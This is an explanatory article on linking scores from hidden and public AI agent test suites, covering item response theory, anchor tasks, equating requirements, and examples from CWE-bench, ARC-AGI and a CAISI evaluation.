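# Linking hidden and public agent test suites with anchor tasks and test equating

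## Why a hidden suite needs a link, and the model behind it

Linking is the part of test theory that relates scores on one test to scores on another. Exam boards use it when pupils sit different versions of the same exam. After equating, the strictest kind of linking, scores from the two versions are interchangeable. Evaluators of AI agents now face the same problem. An agent is a language model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory, retries and a stopping rule. Some evaluators run agents on a public suite, a set of tasks that anyone can read and run, and also on a hidden suite, which only its custodian, such as an institute or a company, can read and run. Other people can do little with the hidden scores until someone links them to a scale they know.

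### Agent tasks, public and hidden

An agent task consists of an environment the agent can act in, a goal, and a rule for scoring the result. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) built 250 such tasks for *CWE-bench*, a test of whether agents can repair insecure software. The environment is a real open-source code repository into which the team injected vulnerabilities. The goal is to audit the code and fix it, and the instruction describes the system and the threats it faces without naming the weakness or the number of places where it occurs. The agent has up to an hour and no internet access. A program then checks whether the known exploits still work and whether the software still functions properly. An attempt scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

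Other suites give partial credit, but the basic models of test-taking assume a pass or fail. Terminal-Bench scores command-line work from 0 to 100, and PaperBench grades attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers against a rubric, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on the tables that AI evaluations produce.

Custodians hide tasks because a published fix can end up in a model's training data, and an agent can then recall the fix instead of working it out. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published 100 of their tasks, with the checking programs, reference repairs and 4,400 recorded attempts, so that anyone can inspect a task and reproduce the scores. They kept the other 150 private, so outsiders can't judge how hard those tasks are or whether they are well made.

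A score of 44% on a hidden suite could come from an average agent on ordinary tasks or an excellent agent on very hard ones. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, a non-public software engineering suite that belongs to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), and 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified. PortBench's tasks could be harder, the model could have memorised public answers, or the two suites could test different skills. The two percentages alone are not enough to determine which of these explains the 30-point gap.

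CWE-bench's public and hidden sets are easier to compare, because one team wrote both and ran the same eleven agents on each. On average, the agents passed 55% of attempts on the public tasks and 54% on the hidden ones. The two sets also rank the agents similarly, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.82 (identical orders would give 1), but Gemini 4 Argon leads on the public set, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tie for the lead on the hidden one. Hy4 Preview scored 52.0% on the public tasks and 44.2% on the hidden ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 41.5% on the public tasks and 47.8% on the hidden ones. Gaps of that size may be due entirely to which tasks happened to land in which set, since with 100 tasks in one set and 150 in the other, the standard error of the difference can reach about 6 points. Even with suites this well matched, a hidden score of 44% gives only a rough estimate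 of a single agent's public score.

### Two exams that share questions

Testing programmes print many versions, or forms, of one test because pupils who had already seen the questions would have an unfair advantage. Cook and Eignor (1991), in *IRT Equating Methods*, give the example of the SAT, the American college admissions test, which then had a new form at every national test date. No two forms are exactly the same difficulty, so a higher score can mean a more able pupil or an easier form.

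*Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) uses an invented example to show how shared questions help separate group ability from test difficulty. Two forms of a 100-question test have 20 questions in common. Group A takes Form 1 and averages 72, and Group B takes Form 2 and averages 77. We can't tell from these averages whether Group B is more able or Form 2 is easier. On the 20 shared questions, however, Group A got 65% right and Group B got 75%. Group B is ahead by 10 percentage points on the shared questions but by only 5 on the whole test, which suggests that Form 2 is harder by about 5 points.

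Kolen warns that this subtraction is a considerable oversimplification, and that a proper equating method might even reverse the conclusion. Even so, results on shared questions let an examiner separate the difference between the groups from the difference between the forms. An anchor task serves the same purpose for agents. Evaluators give it with both suites and use the results to link the two scales.

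### Item response theory

Percentages are poorly suited to such a comparison because they depend on the tasks as much as on the agent. Item response theory (IRT) instead starts from single attempts, recorded in a table with one row per agent, one column per task, and a pass or fail in each cell. For SWE-bench Verified, a suite of real bug reports from software projects, the Stanford AIMS Lab describes a table with 134 rows and 500 columns. Because the scaffold contributes to the result, each combination of model and scaffold has its own row.

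*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that a task's difficulty should depend on how capable the failing agents are, as well as on the share of agents that fail. A task that seven of ten weak agents fail can be far easier than one that seven of ten strong agents fail. IRT therefore estimates agent ability and task difficulty together.

The simplest IRT model takes its name from Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It gives each agent one number, its ability θ, and each task one number, its difficulty b:

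P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The chance of success depends only on the difference between ability θ and difficulty b. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%, so a task's difficulty is the ability at which an agent solves it half the time. The odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal exp(θ − b). One extra unit of ability, called a logit, therefore multiplies an agent's odds on every task by exp(1), about 2.7. The Rasch model is also called 1PL, for "one-parameter logistic", because tasks differ only in difficulty.

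Take an invented agent with θ = 1.0 and three invented tasks:

| Difficulty b | θ − b | Odds of success | Chance under Rasch | Chance if discrimination a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | 0.3 to 1 | 23% | 8% |

Under the Rasch model, the agent solves 1.55 of these tasks on average, an expected score of 52%. Replacing the easiest task with one of difficulty 3.0, which the agent has a 12% chance of solving, lowers the expected score to 28%, even though the agent's ability is still 1.0.

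Calibration reverses the calculation, starting from a table of results and finding the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. If the three difficulties are already known, an agent's estimated ability is the θ at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. An agent that solves two of the three tasks gets θ ≈ 1.8, whichever two it solves. Moses (2025) explains in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that the sum score is what test theory calls a "sufficient statistic", meaning that it contains all the information needed to estimate ability in this model. An agent that solves all three gets no finite estimate, because a higher θ would always fit its results slightly better.

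The last column of the table comes from the two-parameter model, or 2PL, in which each task also has a discrimination a:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. At a = 2, a task separates agents just below its difficulty from agents just above it quite sharply. At a = 0.5, the curve is so flat that the agent in the table would solve the hardest task 35% of the time. Older texts such as *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models* (Harris, 1989) multiply a by 1.7, so discriminations from two sources are not always comparable. A third parameter, which allows for lucky guesses, matters for multiple-choice questions but much less for a software repair that has to pass a battery of tests.

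Harris doubts that many tests, if any, meet the Rasch assumption of equal discrimination, but agent researchers often use the model anyway. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies it to coding agents. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) also uses it, and its fitted values separate passes from failures with an area under the curve of 0.937, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure measures fit to observed results and may not hold for new ones. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) uses a 2PL, which lets discrimination vary between tasks, but its starting assumptions pull every discrimination towards the Rasch value of one.

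The most direct comparison of the Rasch model and the 2PL comes from *Messier* (2026), a corpus of results from many agent benchmarks. The two models put the systems in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This is good evidence that the simpler Rasch model suffices for a ranking, but weaker evidence that it suffices for a link, because a link depends on the distances between agents, and two models can produce the same order with different distances.

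### A scale with no natural zero

Adding 5 to every agent's ability and every task's difficulty leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, so every predicted chance of success also stays the same. No amount of test results can therefore distinguish the original scale from the shifted one.

In the 2PL the size of the unit is arbitrary as well. Cook and Eignor show this in a few lines of algebra. Replace each θ with Aθ + B and each b with Ab + B, and divide each a by A. Then

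(a/A) × ((Aθ + B) − (Ab + B)) = a(θ − b)

and the predictions are what they were before. The Rasch model holds every a at one, which fixes the unit and leaves only the shift B undetermined.

Software has to set the zero of the ability scale somewhere, and a common choice is the average ability of the agents in the table. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do this with their eleven agents. An agent's score then depends on which other agents are included. If a custodian calibrates a hidden suite on eight leading agents, while the public suite's scale comes from a hundred agents ranging from weak to strong, an agent in the middle of the eight gets θ = 0 on the hidden scale and perhaps θ = 1.5 on the public one. The agent's ability is the same in both cases, but a reader who compared the two numbers directly would wrongly conclude that it does much worse on hidden tasks.

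According to Cook and Eignor, IRT ability estimates from an easy form and a hard form agree, within measurement error, provided that the parameters of both forms are already on the same scale. Two suites calibrated separately do not meet this condition, so they need a link. Anchor tasks can supply one because each anchor has a difficulty on both scales, and the difference between the two values estimates the shift between the scales. Several methods can estimate this shift from a whole set of anchors.

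### Tasks above the strongest agent

CWE-bench uses a Rasch model to place agents and tasks on a common scale. Eleven agents made four attempts at each of the 250 tasks, 11,000 attempts in all. The model treats each agent's number of passes out of four on a task as a binomial draw, with the chance of success given by the Rasch formula. Since every agent attempted every task equally often, ranking them by estimated ability gives the same order as ranking them by pass percentage. The model also estimates each task's difficulty on that scale, which the percentages don't provide. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the top tier of four agents, 61% for the middle tier of two, and 42% for the remaining five. The top tier is about 1.5 logits above the lowest, so its odds of success on any task are about 4.6 times as high.

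Sixty-six tasks, roughly a quarter of the suite, have an estimated difficulty (b) above the ability (θ) of the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5. When the team refitted the model to 300 resampled versions of the data, the 95% interval for this count ran from 48 to 78. The arbitrary zero does not affect the count, because θ and b are on the same scale. Claude Opus 5.5 should fail on each of these tasks more often than it succeeds, so the count is a fair measure of how much room the suite leaves for a better agent to score higher.

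An agent has a less than one-half chance of solving a task on a single attempt when the task's difficulty is above the agent's ability, but it can still solve it. Only 20 of the 250 tasks were never solved by any agent, so at least 46 of the 66 tasks in the count have been solved at least once.

The results set no upper limit on the difficulty of the 20 unsolved tasks. Harris points out that LOGIST, a standard estimation program of the time, could not provide parameters for items that all examinees or none answered correctly. The problem is general, because raising b for a task that nobody has solved always improves the fit, so any finite difficulty has to come from a prior assumption or a convention. *Messier* drops such tasks before fitting. An unsolved task is also useless as an anchor until an agent solves it.

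Even a task with a well-estimated difficulty reveals little about an agent whose ability is far below it, because the agent was almost certain to fail. The standard measure is Fisher information, which for one task equals a²P(1 − P). *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* uses it to choose which task to run next. With a = 1, a task provides 0.25 units of information if the agent has an even chance of passing, but only about 0.01 if the agent has a 1% chance. A custodian would need about 25 of the harder tasks to learn as much about the agent's ability as from one well-matched task.

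A task may have a high b for reasons other than the skill the suite is meant to test. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* lists feasibility, strictness of grading, familiarity and noise. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ruled out plainly impossible tasks by accepting a task only if their own reference repair passed both checks. But they also count an attempt as a failure when the model provider's safety filter blocks the request. A task that set off every provider's filter would look very hard in this fit, even if the repair were simple.

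### The claim and its premises

The claim to examine is "this hidden score equals that public score". Spelled out, it means that an agent's result on the hidden suite and a certain result on the public suite correspond to the same θ on one common scale. An evaluator can carry out the arithmetic of a link whether or not the claim is true, so its premises need evidence of their own:

- Both suites measure the same ability. The usual IRT models assume a single underlying ability, and Harris concedes that realistic tests seldom, if ever, satisfy the assumption. In CWE-bench the leading agent changes from one class of security weakness to the next.
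- Anchor tasks are stable, which is to say that they keep their difficulty relative to other tasks from one group of agents, or one date, to another. A public anchor whose solution has reached the training data of newer models would break this premise. The Stanford AIMS Lab raises a further doubt about interactive tasks, whose difficulty may depend on what the agent itself did a few steps earlier.
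- Tasks are independent: at a given ability, success on one says nothing about success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can be more problematic for some AI benchmarks.
- Agents take both suites under equal conditions, with the same scaffold, time limit, number of attempts and access to tools.
- There are enough tasks and enough agents to estimate the link. Harris gives minimums of about 200 test-takers for a program that fits the Rasch model and about 1,000 for LOGIST, and CWE-bench has eleven agents.

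## What equating claims, and the weaker kinds of link

Equating requires scores to be interchangeable, meaning that either can replace the other in any use. If a hidden score of 60% equates to a public score of 85%, a regulator or a customer can use either number and reach the same decisions. Moses describes equating as an adjustment for unintended differences in difficulty between forms that a testing programme builds and administers in the same way. A conversion between two suites is an equating only if the suites and the conversion meet certain conditions.

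### Five requirements

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, discuss five requirements for equating: the tests must measure the same construct, they must be equally reliable, the conversion must be symmetric, test-takers must have no reason to prefer one test (equity), and the conversion must be the same in every population. Textbooks often trace the list to Frederic Lord's 1980 work. According to *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a critical note on the Rasch measurement site, Dorans and Holland credit Lord only with the equity requirement, and Lord did not require equal reliability.

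A construct is the ability that a test measures. If the public suite tests whether agents can repair insecure code and the hidden suite tests whether they can break into networks, the two suites measure different constructs. An agent could do well on one and badly on the other, so no conversion would make 60% on the hidden suite equivalent to 85% on the public suite.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between agents rather than luck. If an agent has an even chance of solving each task, its expected score is 50% on both a hidden suite of 40 tasks and a public suite of 400. With a pass mark of 60%, however, it has about a 13% chance of passing the hidden suite by luck, and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the public one.

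The same example violates equity, which requires that at every level of ability, converted scores from one suite have the same distribution as scores from the other, with the same spread as well as average. A developer with a weak agent would choose the short suite, and a developer with an agent just above the pass mark would choose the long one.

Lord proved that observed scores can be equated under this condition only when the two forms are perfectly reliable or strictly parallel. No real test is perfectly reliable, and strictly parallel forms, which have the same expected score and the same error at every ability, need no conversion. In *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited*, van der Linden found a mistaken assumption in the proof but showed that the theorem still holds because test scores come in discrete steps. He also found that relaxing the problem slightly reverses the result, so that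 any two forms measuring the same ability can be equated. One of his proposals uses a different conversion at each level of ability, so two agents with the same hidden score could get different public equivalents. Moses objects that this approach probably violates other requirements, including population invariance.

Symmetry is easier to check. If 60% on the hidden suite converts to 85% on the public suite, then 85% on the public suite must convert back to 60% on the hidden one.

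For population invariance, a custodian can compute the conversion separately for different groups of agents. Suppose agents with large computing budgets give a public equivalent of 89% for a hidden 60%, agents with small budgets give 81%, and the pooled data give 85%. Dorans and Holland measure such disagreement by the root mean square of the groups' differences from the pooled result, divided by the standard deviation of scores on the target test. With two groups of equal size and a public standard deviation of 15 points, this is

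√(½ × 4² + ½ × 4²) / 15 ≈ 0.27

and full invariance would give zero. In this example the custodian would misstate either group's public equivalent by 4 points if it published only the pooled conversion.

Moses lists a sixth requirement, equal testing conditions, and requires reliability to be high as well as equal. He treats all six requirements as aims that real tests are unlikely to meet perfectly.

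### Why a prediction is not an equating

An evaluator with results from agents that took both suites might fit a regression line and use it to convert scores from one suite to the other. Suppose these agents average 55 on the public suite, with a standard deviation of 15, and 40 on the hidden suite, with a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.8. The evaluator wants the public equivalent of a hidden score of 60, which is two standard deviations above the hidden average.

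Scale alignment, the computation behind equating, matches an agent's standing in the two distributions. Two standard deviations above one average corresponds to two above the other:

public = 55 + (15/10) × (60 − 40) = 85

Regression minimises the error of prediction instead, and its slope includes the correlation:

public = 55 + 0.8 × (15/10) × (60 − 40) = 79

The prediction is lower because part of the agent's lead on the hidden suite comes from luck, or from skills that help only on its tasks. Agents that score 60 on the hidden suite are, on average, less far ahead on the public suite.

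The evaluator could also fit the regression the other way, predicting hidden scores from public ones, and then solve that equation for the public score:

60 = 40 + 0.8 × (10/15) × (public − 55), so public = 92.5

The same data therefore give public equivalents of 79, 85 and 92.5 for one hidden score. The three agree at every score only when the correlation is 1.

Regression fails the symmetry requirement because a hidden score of 60 predicts a public score of 79, but a public score of 79 predicts a hidden score of only about 53. It also fails equity. Predicted scores tend to be closer to the average than actual scores, so a developer with a very strong agent would rather run the public suite than accept a prediction from the hidden one.

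Alignment satisfies symmetry even when it is uninformative. Moses notes that aligning two columns of independent random numbers would yield a table with no predictive value. At a correlation ρ, a regression reduces the uncertainty about an agent's public score by 1 − √(1 − ρ²), compared with guessing the average for every agent. In the example, the reduction is 40%. Neil Dorans recommends publishing an alignment between different tests only if the correlation is at least 0.866, which gives a reduction of at least 50%.

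Moses derives the matching figure, 1 − √(2(1 − ρ)), for an aligned score used as a prediction. It is 37% at a correlation of 0.8 and zero at 0.5. Below 0.5, guessing the average public score every time would be more accurate than using the aligned score.

### Links between tests that differ

Holland sorts all links into predicting, scale aligning and equating. Alignments that fall short of equating differ in which requirements the tests fail.

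The mildest failure is unequal reliability, as with the 40-task and 400-task suites above. Such a link is called "calibration" in older frameworks, including those of Robert Mislevy (1992) and Robert Linn (1993). Moses avoids the word because it can also mean fitting an IRT model or linking tests of different difficulty. Ability estimates from the two suites can share one scale, but those from the short suite have larger errors. Averages over many agents remain comparable, but under a single pass mark, an agent's chance of passing depends on which suite it took.

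Vertical scaling links tests that differ in difficulty and in the pupils who take them, such as third-grade and fourth-grade mathematics tests. An evaluator who writes a harder hidden suite for newer agents faces a similar problem. The results depend on the content of the tests. For example, if schools teach division in the third and fourth grades, pupils in those grades improve more at division than older pupils do. Moses cites a description of such scales as a "folding ruler" and says they do not produce interchangeable scores.

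A concordance aligns two tests with similar uses, lengths and reliabilities but different specifications. The best-known example links the SAT and the ACT, the two large American college admissions tests. Researchers collect the scores of students who took both, exclude those who took them too far apart, and match scores that have the same percentile rank. Mathematics makes up 25% of the ACT's summed score but 50% of the SAT's combined verbal and mathematics score. Largely for this reason, Moses reports, the concordance differs between men and women and across racial and ethnic groups. For a student who is much better at mathematics than at reading, the concordance for all students will tend to underestimate the SAT equivalent of an ACT score.

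Agent suites could easily have the same problem. If security tasks make up a quarter of one software suite and half of another, a concordance built on general-purpose agents will be wrong for an agent trained mainly for security work.

Prediction has the fewest requirements. The two tests need not measure the same ability or be equally reliable, but the analyst needs data from people who took both. The prediction works best for people who resemble that group. Moses, using Mislevy's word, calls predictions about unrepresentative groups or later years "precarious". This is a serious limit for agents, because developers release new models every few months and users most want predictions for the newest ones.

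### Three kinds of hidden suite

The case for equating is strongest when a custodian splits a single pool of tasks at random into two equal halves, publishes one and keeps the other hidden. Random halves measure the same mixture of skills and should be about equally reliable, so equating only has to correct a chance difference in difficulty. Examiners used this design for the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War. They assigned items at random to alternate forms to prevent cheating, compared the forms' difficulty, and treated raw scores as interchangeable on the forms that passed this comparison.

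Equating corrects that difference for all agents at once, but it can't remove chance variation in how a particular agent does on particular tasks. In CWE-bench, Hy4 Preview did better on the public tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the hidden ones, so no single conversion could remove both gaps. Newer models may have trained on the public half, so the custodian's best evidence for equating comes from agents whose training ended before that half was published.

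Different authors who write a hidden suite later may choose longer tasks, stricter checking programs or a different mix of programming languages, even if they work from the same description of the skill. The custodian should therefore assume at most a concordance at first. To claim more, the custodian would need to show that the suites follow the same specification and are about equally reliable, and that different groups of agents give nearly the same conversion. If the new tasks are also much harder, the concordance for weaker agents is based on few successes, and the link becomes closer to vertical scaling.

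If the hidden suite covers another domain, such as planning laboratory experiments, public coding scores can only be used to predict scores on it. The two sets of scores may correlate strongly because newer models tend to be better at most things, but this does not show that the same ability produces both. The custodian can still compare an agent's relative standing on the two suites, for example by reporting that it is in the top tenth for coding but only average for laboratory planning. Testing programmes do this when they put the separate tests of a battery on similar scales, even though the tests measure different things.

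### ARC Prize's public and non-public sets

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, publishes the ARC-AGI tests. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each version has a public set, a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models through their providers' interfaces, and a more tightly guarded private set for competitions.

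The organisation intended the evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-1 to be equally hard, but results from five systems suggested otherwise. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives these scores:

| System | Public | Semi-private |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's GPT-4o program search | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber, a 2020 competition winner | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
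| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

The first two systems are 3 points apart on the public set and 26 points apart on the semi-private one. With 100 semi-private tasks, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Any conversion that fits one of these systems will be far off for the other, so the link fails population invariance. ARC Prize suggested small sets, contamination, overfitting to public examples and uncalibrated difficulty as possible causes, but could not say which was responsible.

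Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *ARC-AGI-2* by testing people. They recruited 407 participants, who made 13,405 attempts at test grids in 90-minute sessions and earned a bonus for each task they solved. They measured a task's difficulty by the share of participants who solved it completely, then sorted tasks into public, semi-private and private sets whose average human accuracy differed by no more than 1 percentage point. Each task in these sets was solved by at least two people. The public training set was not matched in this way, and its tasks are generally easier.

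Equal average human scores are good evidence that the sets are equally hard for people. Applying this to AI systems assumes population invariance between humans and machines. There is reason to doubt this assumption because the team put new tasks preferentially in the private sets and kept already public tasks public. A human volunteer who has seen neither kind finds them equally hard, but a model may have trained on the older ones. Sets with equal averages can also differ in their spread of difficulty. For example, one could consist of medium tasks and another of very easy and very hard ones.

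The evidence from AI systems is mixed. One solver scored 76.11% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). Its developers had tuned it on the 120 public tasks and took the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the ARC-AGI tests as a whole, found drops of 10–20% from public to private sets, but only 13 of its 66 papers reported both scores.

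ARC Prize now accepts a submitted solution for verification only if its public and semi-private scores are within 3 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-2, or within 10 points on ARC-AGI-1. These limits are tolerances and do not convert one score into another. The 3-point limit is strict, since a score of 76% on 120 randomly drawn tasks has a standard error of about 4 points. Because the rule excludes submissions with larger gaps, close public and semi-private scores among accepted submissions are weak evidence that the two sets are equivalent.

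ARC Prize stopped trying to match the sets for ARC-AGI-3, an interactive version in which the test-taker must discover the rules and goal of a small game. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 25 public environments and two non-public sets of 55 each. Ten people tried each environment, and at least two had to complete it. This check shows that people can solve every environment, but it does not make the sets equally hard. The paper describes the non-public environments as significantly harder for both humans and AI, with game mechanics that overlap little with the public ones by design.

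ARC Prize's current testing policy states the opposite, that the public set is harder than the semi-private set. ARC Prize therefore expects higher semi-private scores and allows a difference of up to 15 points. The paper may reflect what the designers intended, and the policy may reflect later scores, but neither document explains the conflict. Outsiders cannot easily settle it with the available data. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announces the release of 342 human replays, all from the public environments, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use* notes that results for individual environments are available only for the public set.

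The developers never put public scores on the official leaderboard and do not regard them as a valid measure of progress towards general intelligence. To show why, they released a program that scores 100% on every public environment by replaying human moves. They also found that a scaffold built by a Duke University team raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public environment but left it at 0% on another. Even two semi-private scores may not be comparable. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used its provider's memory features.

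### Which claims each link supports

On this evidence, ARC-AGI-2's sets are close to equivalent for people but support only a rough comparison for AI systems. ARC-AGI-3's public and semi-private scores do not support even a rough comparison, because it is disputed which are higher.

The weakest useful claim, that two suites rank agents in the same order, needs no conversion at all. For the invented agent with a hidden score of 60%, a custodian could make the following claims:

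| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Same rank order | This agent beats the same rivals on both suites | Its lead is equally large on both |
| Prediction | Similar agents average 79% on the public suite, with a typical error of 9 points | A public 79% predicts a hidden 60% |
| Concordance | Among the agents studied, a hidden 60% marks the same standing as a public 85% | The same conversion holds for a new kind of agent |
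| Alignment with unequal reliability | Both scores estimate the same ability, with different precision | The agent has the same chance of passing either suite |
| Equating | A hidden 60% can replace a public 85% in any use | The agent would score exactly 85% if it took the public suite |

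## Which tasks or agents the two suites share

To link two suites, an evaluator needs results that connect them, so testing programmes plan in advance who takes which test. Their four main designs differ in what the tests share and in what the custodian of a hidden suite would have to reveal.

### Four designs

In the simplest design, a single group takes both tests. Because the same people take both, a difference between the average scores comes from the tests. In schools, pupils tire during the first test or learn something from it that helps them with the second, so examiners usually have half the group take the tests in the opposite order.

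In the random-groups design, examiners assign two tests at random, so the groups taking them have about the same average ability. Each person takes one test, and the tests share no questions. This works well with large groups. If ability has a standard deviation of one logit, the averages of two random groups of 1,000 pupils differ by chance with a standard error of 0.045 logits. For 35 agents split into groups of 17 and 18, the standard error is 0.34 logits, and an error of that size multiplies the odds of success by 1.4. A custodian could reduce the standard error by pairing agents of similar ability before splitting them, but running every agent on both suites is usually better.

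In the common-item design, the groups taking the two tests can differ in ability, but some questions must appear in both tests. Kolen's example of two exam forms with 20 shared questions uses this design, as does any link through anchor tasks.

The common-person design links two tests through test-takers who took both, so the tests need not share any questions. For agents, this is common-agent linking. The agents that took both suites make it possible to put all agents on one scale, including any that took only one suite.

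| Design | What the suites share | What the custodian must publish | Main weakness for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single group | All agents | Each agent's identity and hidden result | Someone must run every agent on both suites |
| Random groups | Nothing, but chance decides which agent takes which suite | How it assigned the agents, and their hidden results | There are too few agents |
| Common items | Anchor tasks | Its agents' results on the anchors and on the hidden suite | Anchors can leak or change in difficulty |
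| Common persons | Some agents | The shared agents' identities, settings and hidden results | Shared agents may not resemble the others |

In all of these designs, the custodian can keep its hidden tasks private by choosing anchors from the public suite and running them alongside its own tasks. If it instead gives outside evaluators anchors from the hidden suite, those tasks are no longer hidden.

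The designs also differ in how many companies see the hidden tasks. Running a hosted model means sending the tasks to the company that hosts it, so a link through twenty agents from ten companies exposes the suite to all ten. A link through anchor tasks can use fewer agents, and so expose the suite to fewer companies.

### Agents that take both suites

Common-person linking is awkward in schools because few pupils have time to take two full exams. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* that it suits language models much better, because models do not tire or improve with practice. A model with fixed weights and an empty memory starts the second suite in the same state as the first, so the order of the suites makes no difference and an evaluator can repeat either one.

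Li and colleagues used this to calibrate five large sets of questions. The largest, HellaSwag, asks a model to choose the right continuation of a short text, and kept 5,600 questions after filtering. Fitting a model with difficulty, discrimination and guessing parameters to all of them together would have taken too much computing, so the team divided the questions into 50 subsets and calibrated each on the same 3,467 models. This gave 50 scales, each with its own zero and unit. The team then rescaled the subsets so that the models' abilities had the same average and spread on each, and applied the same rescaling to the questions.

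This is close to the best possible case. Thousands of models answered every question, and the 50 subsets almost certainly measured the same thing because they came from one benchmark. A custodian has perhaps a few dozen agents and two suites by different authors. Agent tasks also take many steps and usually have a limit on time or computing, while HellaSwag questions need only a single answer.

An agent can also change between one suite and the next. Some scaffolds keep notes from the first suite, and the company providing the model may train on the prompts it receives or replace the model without changing its name. A custodian can prevent most of these changes by fixing the model version, clearing the scaffold's memory and running both suites within a short period.

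The shared agents are often older than the agents that users want to know about. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. They calibrated the questions on 2,998 models released before May 2024, then used them to estimate the abilities of 322 later models. The average error was 0.13–0.16, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3, compared with 0.08–0.12 when they split the models at random. When they instead held out all 321 models of the Mixtral family, the error was about 0.09–0.11. This is encouraging, but the error measures how closely a short test agrees with the full set of questions. If newer models had memorised many of the answers, both tests could overstate their ability by the same amount, and the error would still be small.

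Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are especially useful as shared agents. No company can withdraw them, and the custodian can run them on its own servers, so the hidden tasks never reach the developer. But they tend to be weaker than the best closed models, so they fail most of the hardest hidden tasks, which makes it hard to estimate how difficult those tasks are.

### When a link needs anchor tasks

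Anchor tasks are useful when the custodian has few or no agents that can take both suites, which happens in at least three situations.

Before the custodian finishes the hidden suite, a company may retire a model that appears in the public results, and the custodian can then never run that model on the hidden tasks.

Public results often come from other teams, which use their own scaffolds. The same model then can't serve as a common agent unless we assume the scaffold makes no difference. There can be many combinations of model and scaffold. The data behind *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* include 497 agents, with 216 models and 90 scaffolds.

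A custodian may also have permission to test only some systems. For example, a government institute might get early access to three unreleased models that nobody outside can run on the public suite. Suppose other evaluators have already estimated the difficulties of the public tasks from a hundred agents' results. The institute runs its three agents on the hidden suite and on 30 public tasks, and uses the public results to estimate that their average ability is 1.8 on the public scale. When the hidden suite is calibrated alone, their average ability is set to zero by convention. The institute therefore adds 1.8 to every ability and difficulty on the hidden scale, so a hidden task's difficulty of b = 0.5 becomes 2.3.

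A custodian that has both anchor tasks and common agents can estimate this shift twice. One estimate uses the custodian's own runs of the agents on the public anchors, and the other uses results that others have published for the same agents. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the two sets of runs probably took place under different conditions, and the custodian should find out why before publishing a link.

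### CAISI's link through shared models

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, is a rare public example of a custodian putting a non-public agent suite on the same scale as public ones. (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) CAISI fitted a 1PL model to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. One benchmark was the non-public PortBench, in which an agent must rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. Most of the others were public sets of coding tasks, security challenges, and science and mathematics questions.

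CAISI reports ability in points similar to chess Elo ratings. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success, so one logit is about 174 points.

| Model | Estimated ability, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 is 460 points, or about 2.6 logits, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of success on any task should be about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is about 11 to 18. CAISI does not explain which sources of error its intervals cover, so it is unclear whether they include uncertainty from the link.

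CAISI concluded from the trend in these estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the gap between the two countries is steadier.

CAISI's published account does not mention any designated anchor tasks. PortBench tasks are on the same scale as the public ones because the same models were tested on both and the fit assigns each model a single ability. This is common-agent linking, done in a single calibration. It places PortBench on the common scale even if porting tools and answering science questions require different abilities.

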